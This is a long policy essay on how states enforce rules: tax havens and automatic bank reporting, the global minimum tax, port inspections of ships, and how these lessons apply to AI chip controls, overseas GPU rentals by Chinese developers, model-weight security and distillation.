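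Meacci and colleagues prove that a shrinking budget can create a tipping point only if the lost revenue also weakens something that changes people's incentives, such as fines or education. Stronger sanctions make compliance cheaper to maintain, but beyond a certain level they also make a sudden collapse possible. The model leaves out swamping, since each evader's risk depends on the budget and not on how many others are evading. A tax office that faced both swamping and a shrinking budget would be more fragile than either model implies.

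A smaller tax base is a distant concern for AI regulators. The US export control bureau is small enough for the federal government to afford in almost any economy. A loss of revenue would affect courts, police forces and tax offices sooner because they are far larger.

### Private power and the absent state

Finally, AI might weaken enforcement by making the state look slow and useless beside private alternatives. *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays by the policy analyst Samuel Hammond published by the Foundation for American Innovation, gives the best-known version of this argument. Hammond compares AI to cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. Society could respond by changing its norms, building thicker walls, or creating a powerful state to inspect everyone's glasses. In his view, liberal democracy would be on a "knife edge" between such a state and political collapse.

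In the second part of *AI and Leviathan*, Hammond predicts that liberal governments will lose power relative to private organisations overall, because companies adopt AI faster and constitutional rights restrict governments more than they restrict private organisations. If AI could detect lies perfectly, for example, an American defendant could still refuse to answer the police, but a private club could require a lie-detector test for entry. Hammond cites ride-hailing apps as a small-scale precedent. In about five years, taxis' share of such trips in New York fell from roughly 90% to 10%, and much of the control over drivers moved from a public commission to companies that monitor them through ratings.

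The third part of *AI and Leviathan* describes what could happen if the US government hardly changed. In this scenario, regulators can enforce only "a sliver" of their responsibilities by the early 2030s. The tax authority audits far fewer returns because AI accountants have made everyone's affairs more complicated. Lawsuits overwhelm the courts, so businesses turn to private AI arbitrators, and consumers trust insurers and platforms more than inspectors.

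Hammond presents this scenario as informed speculation. The surge in self-represented plaintiffs fits it so far, but the nearly flat total of federal cases does not. Hammond also cites historical evidence that technology can strengthen a state. A study of the United States between 1817 and 1905 found that railways and the telegraph helped the federal bureaucracy grow by making it easier for politicians to monitor distant officials.

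*Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) makes the more sweeping claim that autonomous AI is creating a kind of power that can't be classed as legal or illegal, and that even authoritarian states will be unable to hold it to account. The article is legal theory and offers no data. It also underestimates how much a state can do through the companies that build and run AI systems. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models within days, without settling whether an AI can break the law. Veitch's argument would be stronger for a system that no identifiable company controlled.

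Loss of legitimacy could do harm long before any of this happens. People who respect the state obey many rules without being forced to. If they lose that respect, the number of committed violators rises. In the swamping example, an increase from 15 to 30 violators was enough to bring down a weakened rule. Schmitz and colleagues note that people's experience of public services strongly predicts their trust in government, so an agency that answers a flood of AI-written requests with fees and delays could lose some of the trust it depends on. But nobody has yet shown that AI has reduced compliance in this way.

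### What AI can do for enforcers

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that AI could make a state either too weak to keep order or protect rights, or too strong for society to restrain. They call these the absent Leviathan and the despotic Leviathan, borrowing from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson the idea that freedom survives in a narrow corridor between the two. AI will let governments see more, because it can analyse huge amounts of data as they arrive, but it will also let companies and individuals hide more behind complicated financial structures and false identities. The paper calls this a "legibility arms race". Samuel Hammond co-wrote the paper, so its account of the absent Leviathan is not independent support for the essays.

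Tax offices have an advantage in using AI for enforcement because they already hold standardised records on almost everyone. Bullock and colleagues describe a field evaluation of a fraud-detection system that correctly identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors checked in person and confirmed that the firms did not exist. But much of the benefit was lost because the tax department had no clear procedure for following up the system's findings, and so acted slowly and inconsistently.

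Automation can also lead officials to pursue the cases that are easiest to automate. The US tax authority uses an automated system to open and run audits of people who claim a tax credit for low-paid workers. The authority concentrates on these people partly because their returns are simple enough for the system's fixed rules. Their audit rate is high, especially for Black single mothers. More capable AI could strengthen enforcement where it has been weakest by reading the complicated returns of the rich, which now take scarce experts a long time.

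For inspections, Brazil's satellite alerts remain the best-measured example of technology that finds violations and helps officers punish them. Customs services could use AI to compare invoices, shipping records and company ownership, and export control agencies could use it to flag small firms that order more servers than they could house. Current models seem well able to do this, but measured results are scarce. Agencies would also need to count false alarms, because each one takes up time that investigators could spend on real cases.

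Governments have also started to use AI on their caseloads. In 21 of the 84 surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected, officials responded with AI tools, for instance to summarise opinion in thousands of public comments or to spot forged medical certificates. Most of these tools handle a single step. Schmitz and colleagues expect that AI agents could help an office handle far more cases, but no government has yet tried them on a large scale.

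Results from other office work are encouraging. Bullock and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than 750 management consultants completed 12% more tasks with AI, and their work was over 40% better, but they did worse on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The experiment used models far weaker than today's, so the gains could now be larger. But unlike consultants, officials may have to defend each decision in court, and many countries restrict their use of automated decisions.

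How much AI helps an enforcer depends on the slowest step in the enforcer's work. In the swamping example, the agency could punish 10 violators a year, and cheaper violations had lowered the tipping point to 25. If AI tripled the number of cases the agency could prove and punish, the tipping point would rise to 75, and the rule would hold even with 30 committed violators. If AI only tripled the number of violations that inspectors found, while the same few lawyers prepared the cases, the tipping point would stay at 25. The Gujarat pollution board had this problem when it doubled its inspections but did not punish most of the newly discovered violations.

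AI regulators face a further difficulty because the most capable tools come from the companies they supervise. If an agency used a developer's model to examine that developer's safety report, the answer might be biased, and the agency might lose access during a dispute. It could compare models from several companies or run an open model on its own computers, though it might have to accept a weaker model.

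### When enforcement works too well

Many laws depend on officials to overlook trivial breaches. Tesla's driving software learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police seldom punish people for this, but the US road safety regulator treated it as a defect, and Tesla recalled the software in 2022. Bullock and colleagues use the case to illustrate "perfect enforcement", in which cheap monitoring makes every small violation punishable. Perfect enforcement might push legislators to repeal bad rules, but until they did, citizens would live under laws much harsher in practice than anyone intended.

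*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI could help a state collect more tax and reduce crime and petty corruption while its citizens lose their influence over it. States have treated their citizens tolerably well partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers, police and clerks. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care whether its people were educated or content. Automated police would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Laws that AI wrote and interpreted could become too complicated for people to use in their own defence.

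Kulveit and colleagues offer the rentier state as their closest precedent. It is funded by income such as oil revenue, so it can be less responsive to its people. The comparison supports the idea that AI income could have the same effect, but doesn't show that it must. Norway was a democracy with strong institutions before it found oil, and it has remained one. Countries whose courts and elections work well when AI income arrives may have a similar advantage, though AI could also replace police officers and judges, which oil never did.

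Human staff can also limit abuse by exposing it. The public heard about the alleged interference with chip-smuggling cases at the US Commerce Department because insiders talked to journalists. An AI system told to close 50 investigations might simply close them. Greater capacity would have done little in that department without the will to enforce the rule, and if fewer people had been involved, outsiders might never have learned that the will was missing.

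A state could become despotic towards ordinary people while hardly governing powerful companies. Mann saw a milder form of this imbalance in capitalist democracies long before modern AI. Governments already hold the records they need to check a cleaner's tax return, but a frontier developer controls most of the evidence about its models and can pay for better lawyers. AI would widen the gap if officials used it wherever data were easiest to get.

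Bullock and colleagues recommend keeping people in charge of important decisions and designing systems that give officials the facts they need without exposing everything else. Human review takes staff time, though. If it takes a day to examine a case properly, one official can handle about 200 a year, so reviewing 10,000 cases flagged by software would take 50 officials a year. At ten minutes per case, one official could get through them all in about a year, but mostly by approving what the software had already decided.

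## How offshore finance escaped national rules and what brought some of it back

A tax office with excellent staff and software can still miss income it never hears about. Rich people have exploited this for about a century by keeping money in places whose banks did not report to foreign tax offices. Since 2010, governments have recovered part of what they lost. Offshore finance therefore provides evidence on how people escape a state's reach and how states can extend it.

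### What a secrecy jurisdiction sells

A secrecy jurisdiction is a country or territory whose laws help outsiders hide ownership or income from their home state. Many also charge little or no tax, so most researchers call them tax havens. Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues (2023), in *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024*, trace the offshore business to Switzerland in the 1920s. Some customers want to evade tax, and others want to buy investments that cost more at home, hide assets from a spouse or creditor, get around sanctions or launder money.

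The report, by a research laboratory called the EU Tax Observatory, estimates that households held $12 trillion of financial wealth offshore at the end of 2022, equal to 12% of world output. The estimate relies partly on a gap in official statistics, which record more liabilities than assets worldwide. If a French resident owns American shares through a Swiss bank, for example, the United States records a liability to foreigners, but neither France nor Switzerland records an asset.

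Owning a foreign account is legal, but the owner usually has to declare the income. Domestic banks often report interest directly to the tax office, so customers have little chance to hide it. Until 2017, most offshore banks told foreign tax offices nothing unless asked about a particular person. Alstadsæter and colleagues cite evidence that owners failed to declare about 90% of offshore wealth before the 2010s.

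This business suits small countries because they have little tax revenue to lose. Suppose a small territory collects $20 million by taxing $100 million of company profits at 20%. If it cuts its rate to 2% and foreign companies shift $10 billion of profits there on paper, its revenue rises to $202 million. The countries that lost those profits collect $2 billion less, if they also taxed at 20%. A large country that made the same cut would lose far more revenue on the profits it already taxed. Secrecy similarly brings in fees and jobs while other countries bear the harm.

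Shell companies, which have no real business of their own, make it harder to find out who owns an account. A French saver might have a lawyer set up a company in Panama, which then opens an account in Switzerland, so the account appears to belong to a Panamanian customer. A trust in a third country could own the company, and hired directors could sign its papers. French investigators might need answers from all three countries to connect the saver to the money, and a refusal from any one could stop the inquiry. Shell companies can hide the buyers of smuggled chips in the same way.

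*The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) reports that almost a quarter of the deposits in tax havens, about $550 billion, belonged on paper to residents of other havens in the first half of 2011. But a shell company that owns a deposit on paper does not necessarily hide the real owner from the bank. Anti-money-laundering rules require banks to know who really owns the assets they manage, so the bank should have the information that the tax office lacks.

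### The treaties of 2009

In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 group of large economies threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties on sharing tax information. The G20 declared the era of bank secrecy over, and havens signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year.

The treaties were weak because a tax office could request information only about a specific taxpayer, and needed well-documented grounds for suspicion. The United States made 894 requests under its more than 80 tax treaties between 2006 and 2010, yet a single Swiss bank admitted having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. The target of 12 treaties per haven was also low. If all 52 havens had signed exactly 12, the treaties would have covered fewer than 6% of the roughly 11,000 possible pairings. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009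 were with other havens, which did not help the countries losing tax revenue.

Johannesen and Zucman tested the treaties with confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements, which collects statistics from banks around the world. The data showed, for example, how much French residents held in Swiss banks in each quarter from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. They covered 13 havens, which held about 75% of deposits in all the havens that reported to the bank. The basic model was

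log(Dᵢⱼq) = α + β · Sᵢⱼq + γᵢⱼ + θq + εᵢⱼq

where D is the deposits that residents of country i hold in haven j in quarter q, and S is 1 if the two have a treaty and 0 if they don't. The γ term accounts for lasting differences between pairs, such as distance, θ accounts for events that affect every pair, such as the financial crisis, and ε is the remaining error. The effect of a treaty is β, which came out at about −0.116, a fall in deposits of 11%.

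Companies that the treaties did not affect also hold deposits in havens. If tax evaders owned half of the money, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, their deposits fell by about 22%. Even a small risk of discovery therefore changed some people's behaviour. The treaties did not affect deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, so a general decline in the havens that signed is unlikely to explain the fall.

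The study found no significant repatriation, and total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion. The havens that cooperated least gained business from those that cooperated more. When a country signed a treaty with one haven, its residents' deposits rose by about 1.2% in each haven that had no treaty with that country, but did not rise in havens that had one. Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the required standard, gained 60% in deposits between 2007 and 2011, while Guernsey signed 19 and lost 15%.

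For example, after France and Switzerland agreed to share information, someone secretly taped one of France's richest people and her wealth manager discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. The manager suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had a similar agreement with France. The money went back to France only after the tapes became public.

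Swiss figures give little sign that owners left their money where it was and started to declare it. In 2011 French residents declared only about 10% of the interest they earned in Switzerland, and declarations rose no faster in countries with a Swiss treaty than in those without one. The estimated effect on movement between havens disappeared when Johannesen and Zucman allowed for everything that changed in each haven from year to year, and the data left out shares and bonds. Owners who used shell companies may have responded more strongly than the main estimate suggests.

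### Who asked for identification

A country can adopt strict rules on shell companies without making the firms that sell them comply. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested this for their 2014 book *Global Shell Games* by posing as customers and approaching corporate service providers, the firms that set up companies for a fee. International standards require these firms to collect proof of their customers' identities.

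The team used 21 fictitious identities, some harmless and others resembling money launderers, corrupt officials or people financing terrorism. It sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 providers in 182 countries. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% did not ask for any identity documents, according to *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a summary by the research network EGAP.

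Providers in tax havens and poorer countries followed the rules better than those in rich countries. An untraceable company was about three times as hard to obtain in a haven as in a rich country. A later study, *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), covered 176 countries and found the same ranking. References to international law made a difference in havens.

A lack of state capacity can't explain this result, because the United States and Britain have far more officials and money than most havens. A likelier explanation is that rich countries had pressed havens to supervise their providers and done less about their own. The emails can't show how many providers would have completed a sale, since some might have asked for documents later. Firms that didn't reply may also have been refusing. Still, the experiment suggests that a country's wealth or reputation is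 a poor guide to its enforcement.

Providers also responded to the risk of punishment. They made fewer offers when terrorism or the US tax authority was mentioned, according to *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), and the tax authority evidently worried some firms well outside the United States.

### Automatic reporting by banks

The United States used that influence in the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, or FATCA, which it passed in 2010 and put into effect in 2014. The law requires foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans. A bank that refuses faces a heavy tax on payments it receives from the United States. Few international banks can do without American investments or dollar business, so the threat of the tax put pressure even on banks that US inspectors could not enter.

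Other countries followed with the Common Reporting Standard, announced in 2014. Under it, a bank identifies customers who live abroad and reports their balances and investment income to its own tax authority, which sends the information to each customer's home country every year. This happens whether or not anyone suspects the customer of evading tax. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026) reports that the number of participating tax administrations rose from 118 in 2022 to 125 in 2025.

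Alstadsæter and colleagues estimated that offshore tax evasion had fallen by a factor of about three in less than ten years. The key evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers looked for people who had moved money to or from their own account at a foreign bank in two consecutive years. They must have had an account at the end of the first year, so the bank should have reported it, but in about 30% of cases no report arrived.

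The observatory assumed that 30% of offshore wealth goes unreported worldwide and made three guesses about how much of it the owners still declare.

| Scenario | Share of unreported wealth that escapes tax | Share of reported wealth that escapes tax | Share of all offshore wealth that escapes tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 0% | 15% |
| Central | 90% | 0% | 27% |
| High | 100% | 10% | 37% |

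From a starting point of 90%, evasion fell by a factor of about 6 in the low scenario and about 2.4 in the high one. It is fairly certain that evasion fell, but the estimated size of the fall depends heavily on Denmark, a small, rich country with an effective tax administration. The central scenario uses the old evasion rate of 90%, which may not apply to the people who still escape reporting.

Matching global totals can hide a large gap between the wealth households hold offshore and the amount banks report. Banks reported $12 trillion through the system for 2021, almost exactly what the observatory thought households in participating countries held offshore, but the Danish data showed that at least 30% of the reported wealth did not belong to households. Parrinello's more recent review found that reported wealth in havens was about 40% below the estimated amount.

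Boas, Collin and colleagues, in *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?*, used data from more countries and found that reporting covered between 38% and 93% of offshore wealth, depending on the country. If 90% of unreported wealth still escaped tax, a country at the bottom of that range would fail to tax about 56% of its residents' offshore wealth, and one at the top about 6%. The average fall may therefore be a poor guide to the fall in a particular country.

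### Why this worked better than the treaties

Making banks report solved the main problem with the treaties, because tax offices no longer had to know whom to ask about. The banks already held the records, and large international banks had reputations to protect. The system works less well when the duty to report falls on firms other than banks. Parrinello describes a study of leaked data from an Isle of Man bank, where the rules passed the duty to report 81% of the relevant wealth to smaller firms, such as investment funds and trust companies. Some of these firms belonged to the customers they were supposed to report.

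Wide coverage left evaders fewer places to move money, but they still found gaps. After some countries began selling citizenship, bank deposits from those countries in havens rose by about 50%, since a new passport can mislead a bank about where its customer lives. About 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British property, which the reporting rules did not cover. The United States receives information under FATCA but has not joined the common standard, and research suggests some deposits moved there from havens. Governments plan to extend the reporting rules to cryptocurrency from 2027, and 76 countries had committed to this by January 2026.

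Havens also have to make their banks comply. Parrinello cites a study finding that repatriation rose by up to 73% where havens enforced the standard strongly, while depositors did not respond where enforcement was weak. A haven's regulator has little reason to be strict, since other countries collect the extra tax. In some places the penalty for failing to report is as low as $762.

No study cleanly separates the effects of the dollar threat, reporting by banks and wide coverage, which probably depended on one another. FATCA showed that banks could do the reporting and made refusal expensive. The Common Reporting Standard then gave other countries information they could not have demanded alone.

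Poorer countries have benefited less. To receive data, a country usually has to collect and send comparable data itself, which requires secure computers and trained staff. It must also match the reports it receives to its own taxpayers. Even in Denmark and Britain, officials could identify the real owners of only 60% of the shell-type companies that banks should report. Automatic exchange improves detection, but each tax office still has to check the returns, bill the taxpayer and collect the money.

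### The minimum tax and the American exemption

Companies can avoid tax openly by recording profits in a country with a low rate. Alstadsæter and colleagues estimate that multinationals shifted $1 trillion to tax havens in 2022, which cost governments the equivalent of nearly 10% of the corporate tax they collected. In 2021 more than 140 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinationals with annual revenue above €750 million.

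If a company earns $1 billion in a haven and pays 5% there, it owes a 10% top-up, or $100 million, leaving aside a deduction for real staff and buildings. The haven can collect this itself. If it doesn't, the country where the company is headquartered can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the company operates can. The haven therefore gains little by keeping its rate low, even if it never agreed to the rule, because another country will collect the difference.

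More than 65 countries had begun to implement the global minimum tax by January 2026, according to CBA Newsroom's *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that coordinates the rules, estimated that the tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion in its first year, or 2.4% to 3.4% of global corporate tax revenue, as the US radio station WDEZ reported. The observatory had calculated that a 15% tax without loopholes would raise about 9% of that revenue. The OECD also compared companies just above and below the revenue threshold and found limited evidence of any effect on investment or jobs.

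Some of the money has gone to the havens. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) collects press reports that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls, and that Guernsey's treasury lead said fewer than 10% of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax. Ireland expects €5 billion next year and about €3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026). This revenue helps explain why small states went along with the tax, but it is a poor measure of success because the aim was to make companies pay more and shift less profit.

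The United States has won an exemption from the rules that extend the global minimum tax across borders. In January 2026, 147 countries and territories accepted a package that excludes American-owned groups from the top-up taxes that a headquarters country or other countries can charge. According to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026), the justification is that US law already taxes these groups enough. The accounting firm RSM noted that only the United States qualified at the time. The FACT Coalition, which campaigns against financial secrecy, doubts that the US tax system meets the criteria for the exemption.

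American groups still have to pay a haven's own top-up tax, as Grant Thornton's *OECD side by side Pillar 2* points out. City AM's *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump’s exemption* adds that a haven can't offer a lower rate to American groups alone and still have its top-up tax recognised. But a haven could abandon the tax if most of its investors were American. No other country could then collect the difference from those groups, so the old incentive to undercut would return. This matters because US multinationals account for about 40% of global profit shifting. The exemption began only in 2026, so the first-year revenue doesn't reflect it.

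The Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* argues that global coordination was probably unnecessary, because tax rates rose most for companies whose home country imposed its own top-up tax, which countries could have adopted by themselves. But a government that acts alone puts its own companies at a disadvantage, so it may hesitate unless others commit too.

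### Ships that choose their flag

Shipowners can also choose which country's rules apply to them. A ship has the nationality of the country that registers it, and that country is mainly responsible for its safety and working conditions. A Greek owner can register a ship in Panama or Liberia, under what critics call a flag of convenience. The registry earns fees, and the owner may get lower taxes and cheaper crews. If the ship sinks or spills oil, the damage usually happens outside the country that registered it.

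But ships have to enter ports to earn money, and port officials can board them there. In 1978 the Amoco Cadiz, a tanker flying the Liberian flag, ran aground off Brittany and caused an enormous oil spill. Four years later, European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum, under which they inspect foreign ships against international standards and share the results. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it. Ports can ban ships that have been detained repeatedly, and inspectors check ships more often if their flag has a poor record.

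Port inspection makes sanctions much easier to enforce, and it doesn't require the flag state's agreement. A regulator who fines a foreign company has to collect the money, whereas a port official already has the ship, and each day of detention costs the owner income. A registry with a bad reputation also loses customers, which gives it a reason to improve.

The system still needs trained inspectors and ports that do not relax inspections to attract traffic. Inspectors can examine hulls and documents, but they see little of what a crew does at sea. Owners can also avoid strict ports, as many owners of old tankers carrying sanctioned oil do. Port inspection therefore works best on ships that need to trade with countries that enforce the rules.

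### Money, chips and model weights

AI chips resemble ships in some ways and bank deposits in others. Model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model, are much harder to control than either, because a file can be in many places at once.

| | Money in a bank | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens when it moves | The balance leaves one account and enters another | The chip leaves one building and enters another | The original stays and a copy appears elsewhere |
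| Who could report it | Banks | Manufacturers, cloud companies and data centre operators | Developers and hosting companies, if the holder uses them |
| What the holder still needs | Banks that will accept and transfer the money | Electricity, cooling, repairs and replacements | Chips to run the model |
| What finding it achieves | The state can claim unpaid tax | The state can seize or disconnect the chip | The state can delete one copy |

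Because chips are physical and traceable, chip registers and customer checks by cloud companies could work much like reporting by banks. The Isle of Man case suggests keeping the duty to report with large companies that have something to lose, because if the duty passed to each small reseller, some smugglers would be responsible for reporting themselves.

Belfield's penalty for companies that refuse oversight is the loss of access to new chips, which could work as the loss of dollar business did under FATCA. It could work even on a data centre operator in a country that did not cooperate. The threat is strongest while buyers have no good alternative, and weaker against an operator that already has all the chips it needs. It also depends on the United States, which has been more willing to impose reporting on others than to join the common standard. If the United States exempted its own AI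 companies from an international agreement, the exemption would cover many of the leading developers.

If rules covered only some countries, chips would probably move to the others, as deposits did, but more slowly. Money can change banks in a day, whereas a large cluster needs a building and a power supply. That delay gives officials time to notice a new site and press the host country to act.

States can't wait years to enforce controls on model weights, as they can with taxes, because a regulator that discovers a stolen model can't be sure of recovering every copy. A tax office that discovers a hidden account years later can still demand the tax with interest. Copying a model is also quick. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, and an ordinary one-gigabit connection can transfer that in about four and a half hours. The transfer might leave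 traces on the developer's network, but no bank or port has to handle the copy afterwards.

Governments can also tolerate some tax evasion, but they may not be able to tolerate even one theft of a dangerous model. Control over chips would still limit what the thieves could do, since serving a frontier model to millions of users takes many chips. Running a few copies takes far fewer, though, and a few copies might be enough for a cyberattack.

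## AI activity beyond the reach of national enforcers

Copying a model's weights is one way to move AI work beyond a state's reach. Developers can also rent chips abroad, work under a rival government, publish their models for anyone to run, or spread training across many small sites. An AI agent might also cause harm when there is nobody behind it for a court to punish. By late 2026 chip rental was a large business, while agents with no operator were still mostly hypothetical.

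### Renting chips in other countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could use advanced Nvidia chips without importing them. Its engineers could work in Shenzhen while using chips in Johor, in southern Malaysia. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," the investor Stephen Wu explains in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

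Enforcement could not begin because a legal chip rental gave officials no violation to detect. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was still working out how Chinese firms rented chips overseas. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, had drawn attention to the gap. That summer, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

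The law was also unclear. On 31 May, BIS (2026) said that exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with Chinese headquarters, even outside China, but told genuine data centre operators that they did not have to stop their existing work. The government might therefore have trouble punishing anyone for rentals that began before the November rule.

That rule took effect on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will supply "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such companies after it has bought the chips. Separately, exporters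 need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that US export rules use to compare chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. By the earlier estimate of an H100's useful speed, 760 of them would take about 38 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, but more than ten years for 10²⁶. A Chinese company could still train a modest model below the limit, but would need far more chips to train a frontier model. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, considers the threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

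### What the new rule needs from its enforcers

Data centres now have to find out who their customers are and who owns those customers. The rule requires "robust due diligence" (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). As with banks and offshore accounts, the duty falls on firms that already hold the records. But Chinese companies dominate the rental market in South-East Asia, according to Garcia Herrero, so a data centre that checked thoroughly might lose its main customers. BIS would need inspectors or informants to find the operators that avoided checking.

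Licensing could become the first bottleneck. Data centres that already supplied significant computing power to these companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's publication, to obtain a licence. Chip companies reported that applications for shipments to allies took an average of 76 days in early 2025. If these applications took as long, an operator would have had to apply within two weeks of publication to get an answer in time. The bureau might handle these cases faster, or refuse most of them without much study, but it has lost many of the people who would do the work.

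The rule came partly from distrust inside the government. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The White House and Treasury were evidently willing to restrict rentals, but the bureau they bypassed still has to enforce the rule, under the same leaders whom CBS's sources accuse of holding back investigations.

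Washington also has some leverage over the countries that host the data centres. The Commerce Department has said it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and it may respond with import restrictions, new licensing rules or blacklisting. These countries have a lot to lose. Malaysia, for example, attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). That investment gives it a reason to welcome Chinese customers, but its data centres also need American chips, so it can't easily ignore the United States.

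Malaysia has cooperated so far. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia advised data centre operators not to host or serve seven companies on the US blacklist, which by then included Megaspeed. Advice is weaker than an order, and a list of seven names is much easier to follow than a rule that requires tracing a customer's ultimate owner.

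The rule seems to have had an early effect, judging by rental prices. The price of an hour on Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. Stan (2026) reports in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that Asian data centres were trying to sell their spare capacity to American customers. Prices can fall for other reasons, and a few weeks is too short to show whether Chinese customers have left or only changed how they rent.

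Nvidia had already started to restrict rentals before the rule. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. That would still leave up to 49% for Chinese customers, a much looser limit than the government's. Downing also reports that the black-market price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million. Ending legal rentals could raise that price further, which would make smugglers harder to deter.

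### Developers under a rival government

Chinese developers have to follow Beijing's AI rules, but American and European officials can't inspect their laboratories or question their staff without China's consent. Even if a foreign regulator knew that a Chinese lab had trained a dangerous model, it could hardly enforce a penalty, but it can restrict what the lab needs from abroad.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, usually leaves six months between major releases, but it expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is the company's own forecast, relayed by unnamed sources, and it assumes a complete loss of access. If it is right, a shortage of chips could slow a developer that no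 American regulator can inspect or fine.

Moonshot may still have access to some chips, however. In early November it was reportedly looking to rent Nvidia chips from European neoclouds, which are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, according to Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. The new rule covers data centres in Europe too, though. Documents obtained by Bloomberg appear to show Moonshot agreeing to rent 32 servers with B300 chips inside China, where US law bars their sale. Moonshot disputes the documents, as Stan (2026) notes in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*. Other Chinese companies had hurried to secure overseas capacity before any new restrictions arrived, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

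The companies are also adapting. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release a model called GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. The new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has only 750 billion parameters. The company says it performs as well as models three or four times larger. China's chipmakers are improving, and Nvidia's chips "are no longer the only path", according to Poe Zhao, an analyst quoted by China Money Network. American leverage over Chinese developers could therefore shrink, and the restrictions give China more reason to end its dependence on American chips.

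### Copying what a model can do

A developer can also copy some of a stronger model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the developer collects the stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model on them. Many companies legitimately distill their own models, for example to make a small, cheap version of a large one. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models.

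In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024 from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and believe the Chinese government probably knew about it.

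In July talks with the United States, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The American advisory accepts that the technique is generally legitimate, so the dispute is over who may use it on whose models and how much it has helped Chinese developers. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

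Detection is difficult because the copying looks like ordinary use. Billions of tokens is far less than popular AI services handle for their paying customers, and a small amount compared with the trillions that developers use to train a large model. Getting redress is even harder, because a breach of a company's terms of use is normally a matter for a civil court, and a company that won in California would have to collect the damages in China. The advisory publicises the accusations and gives American companies advice on protecting themselves, but it imposes no penalty.

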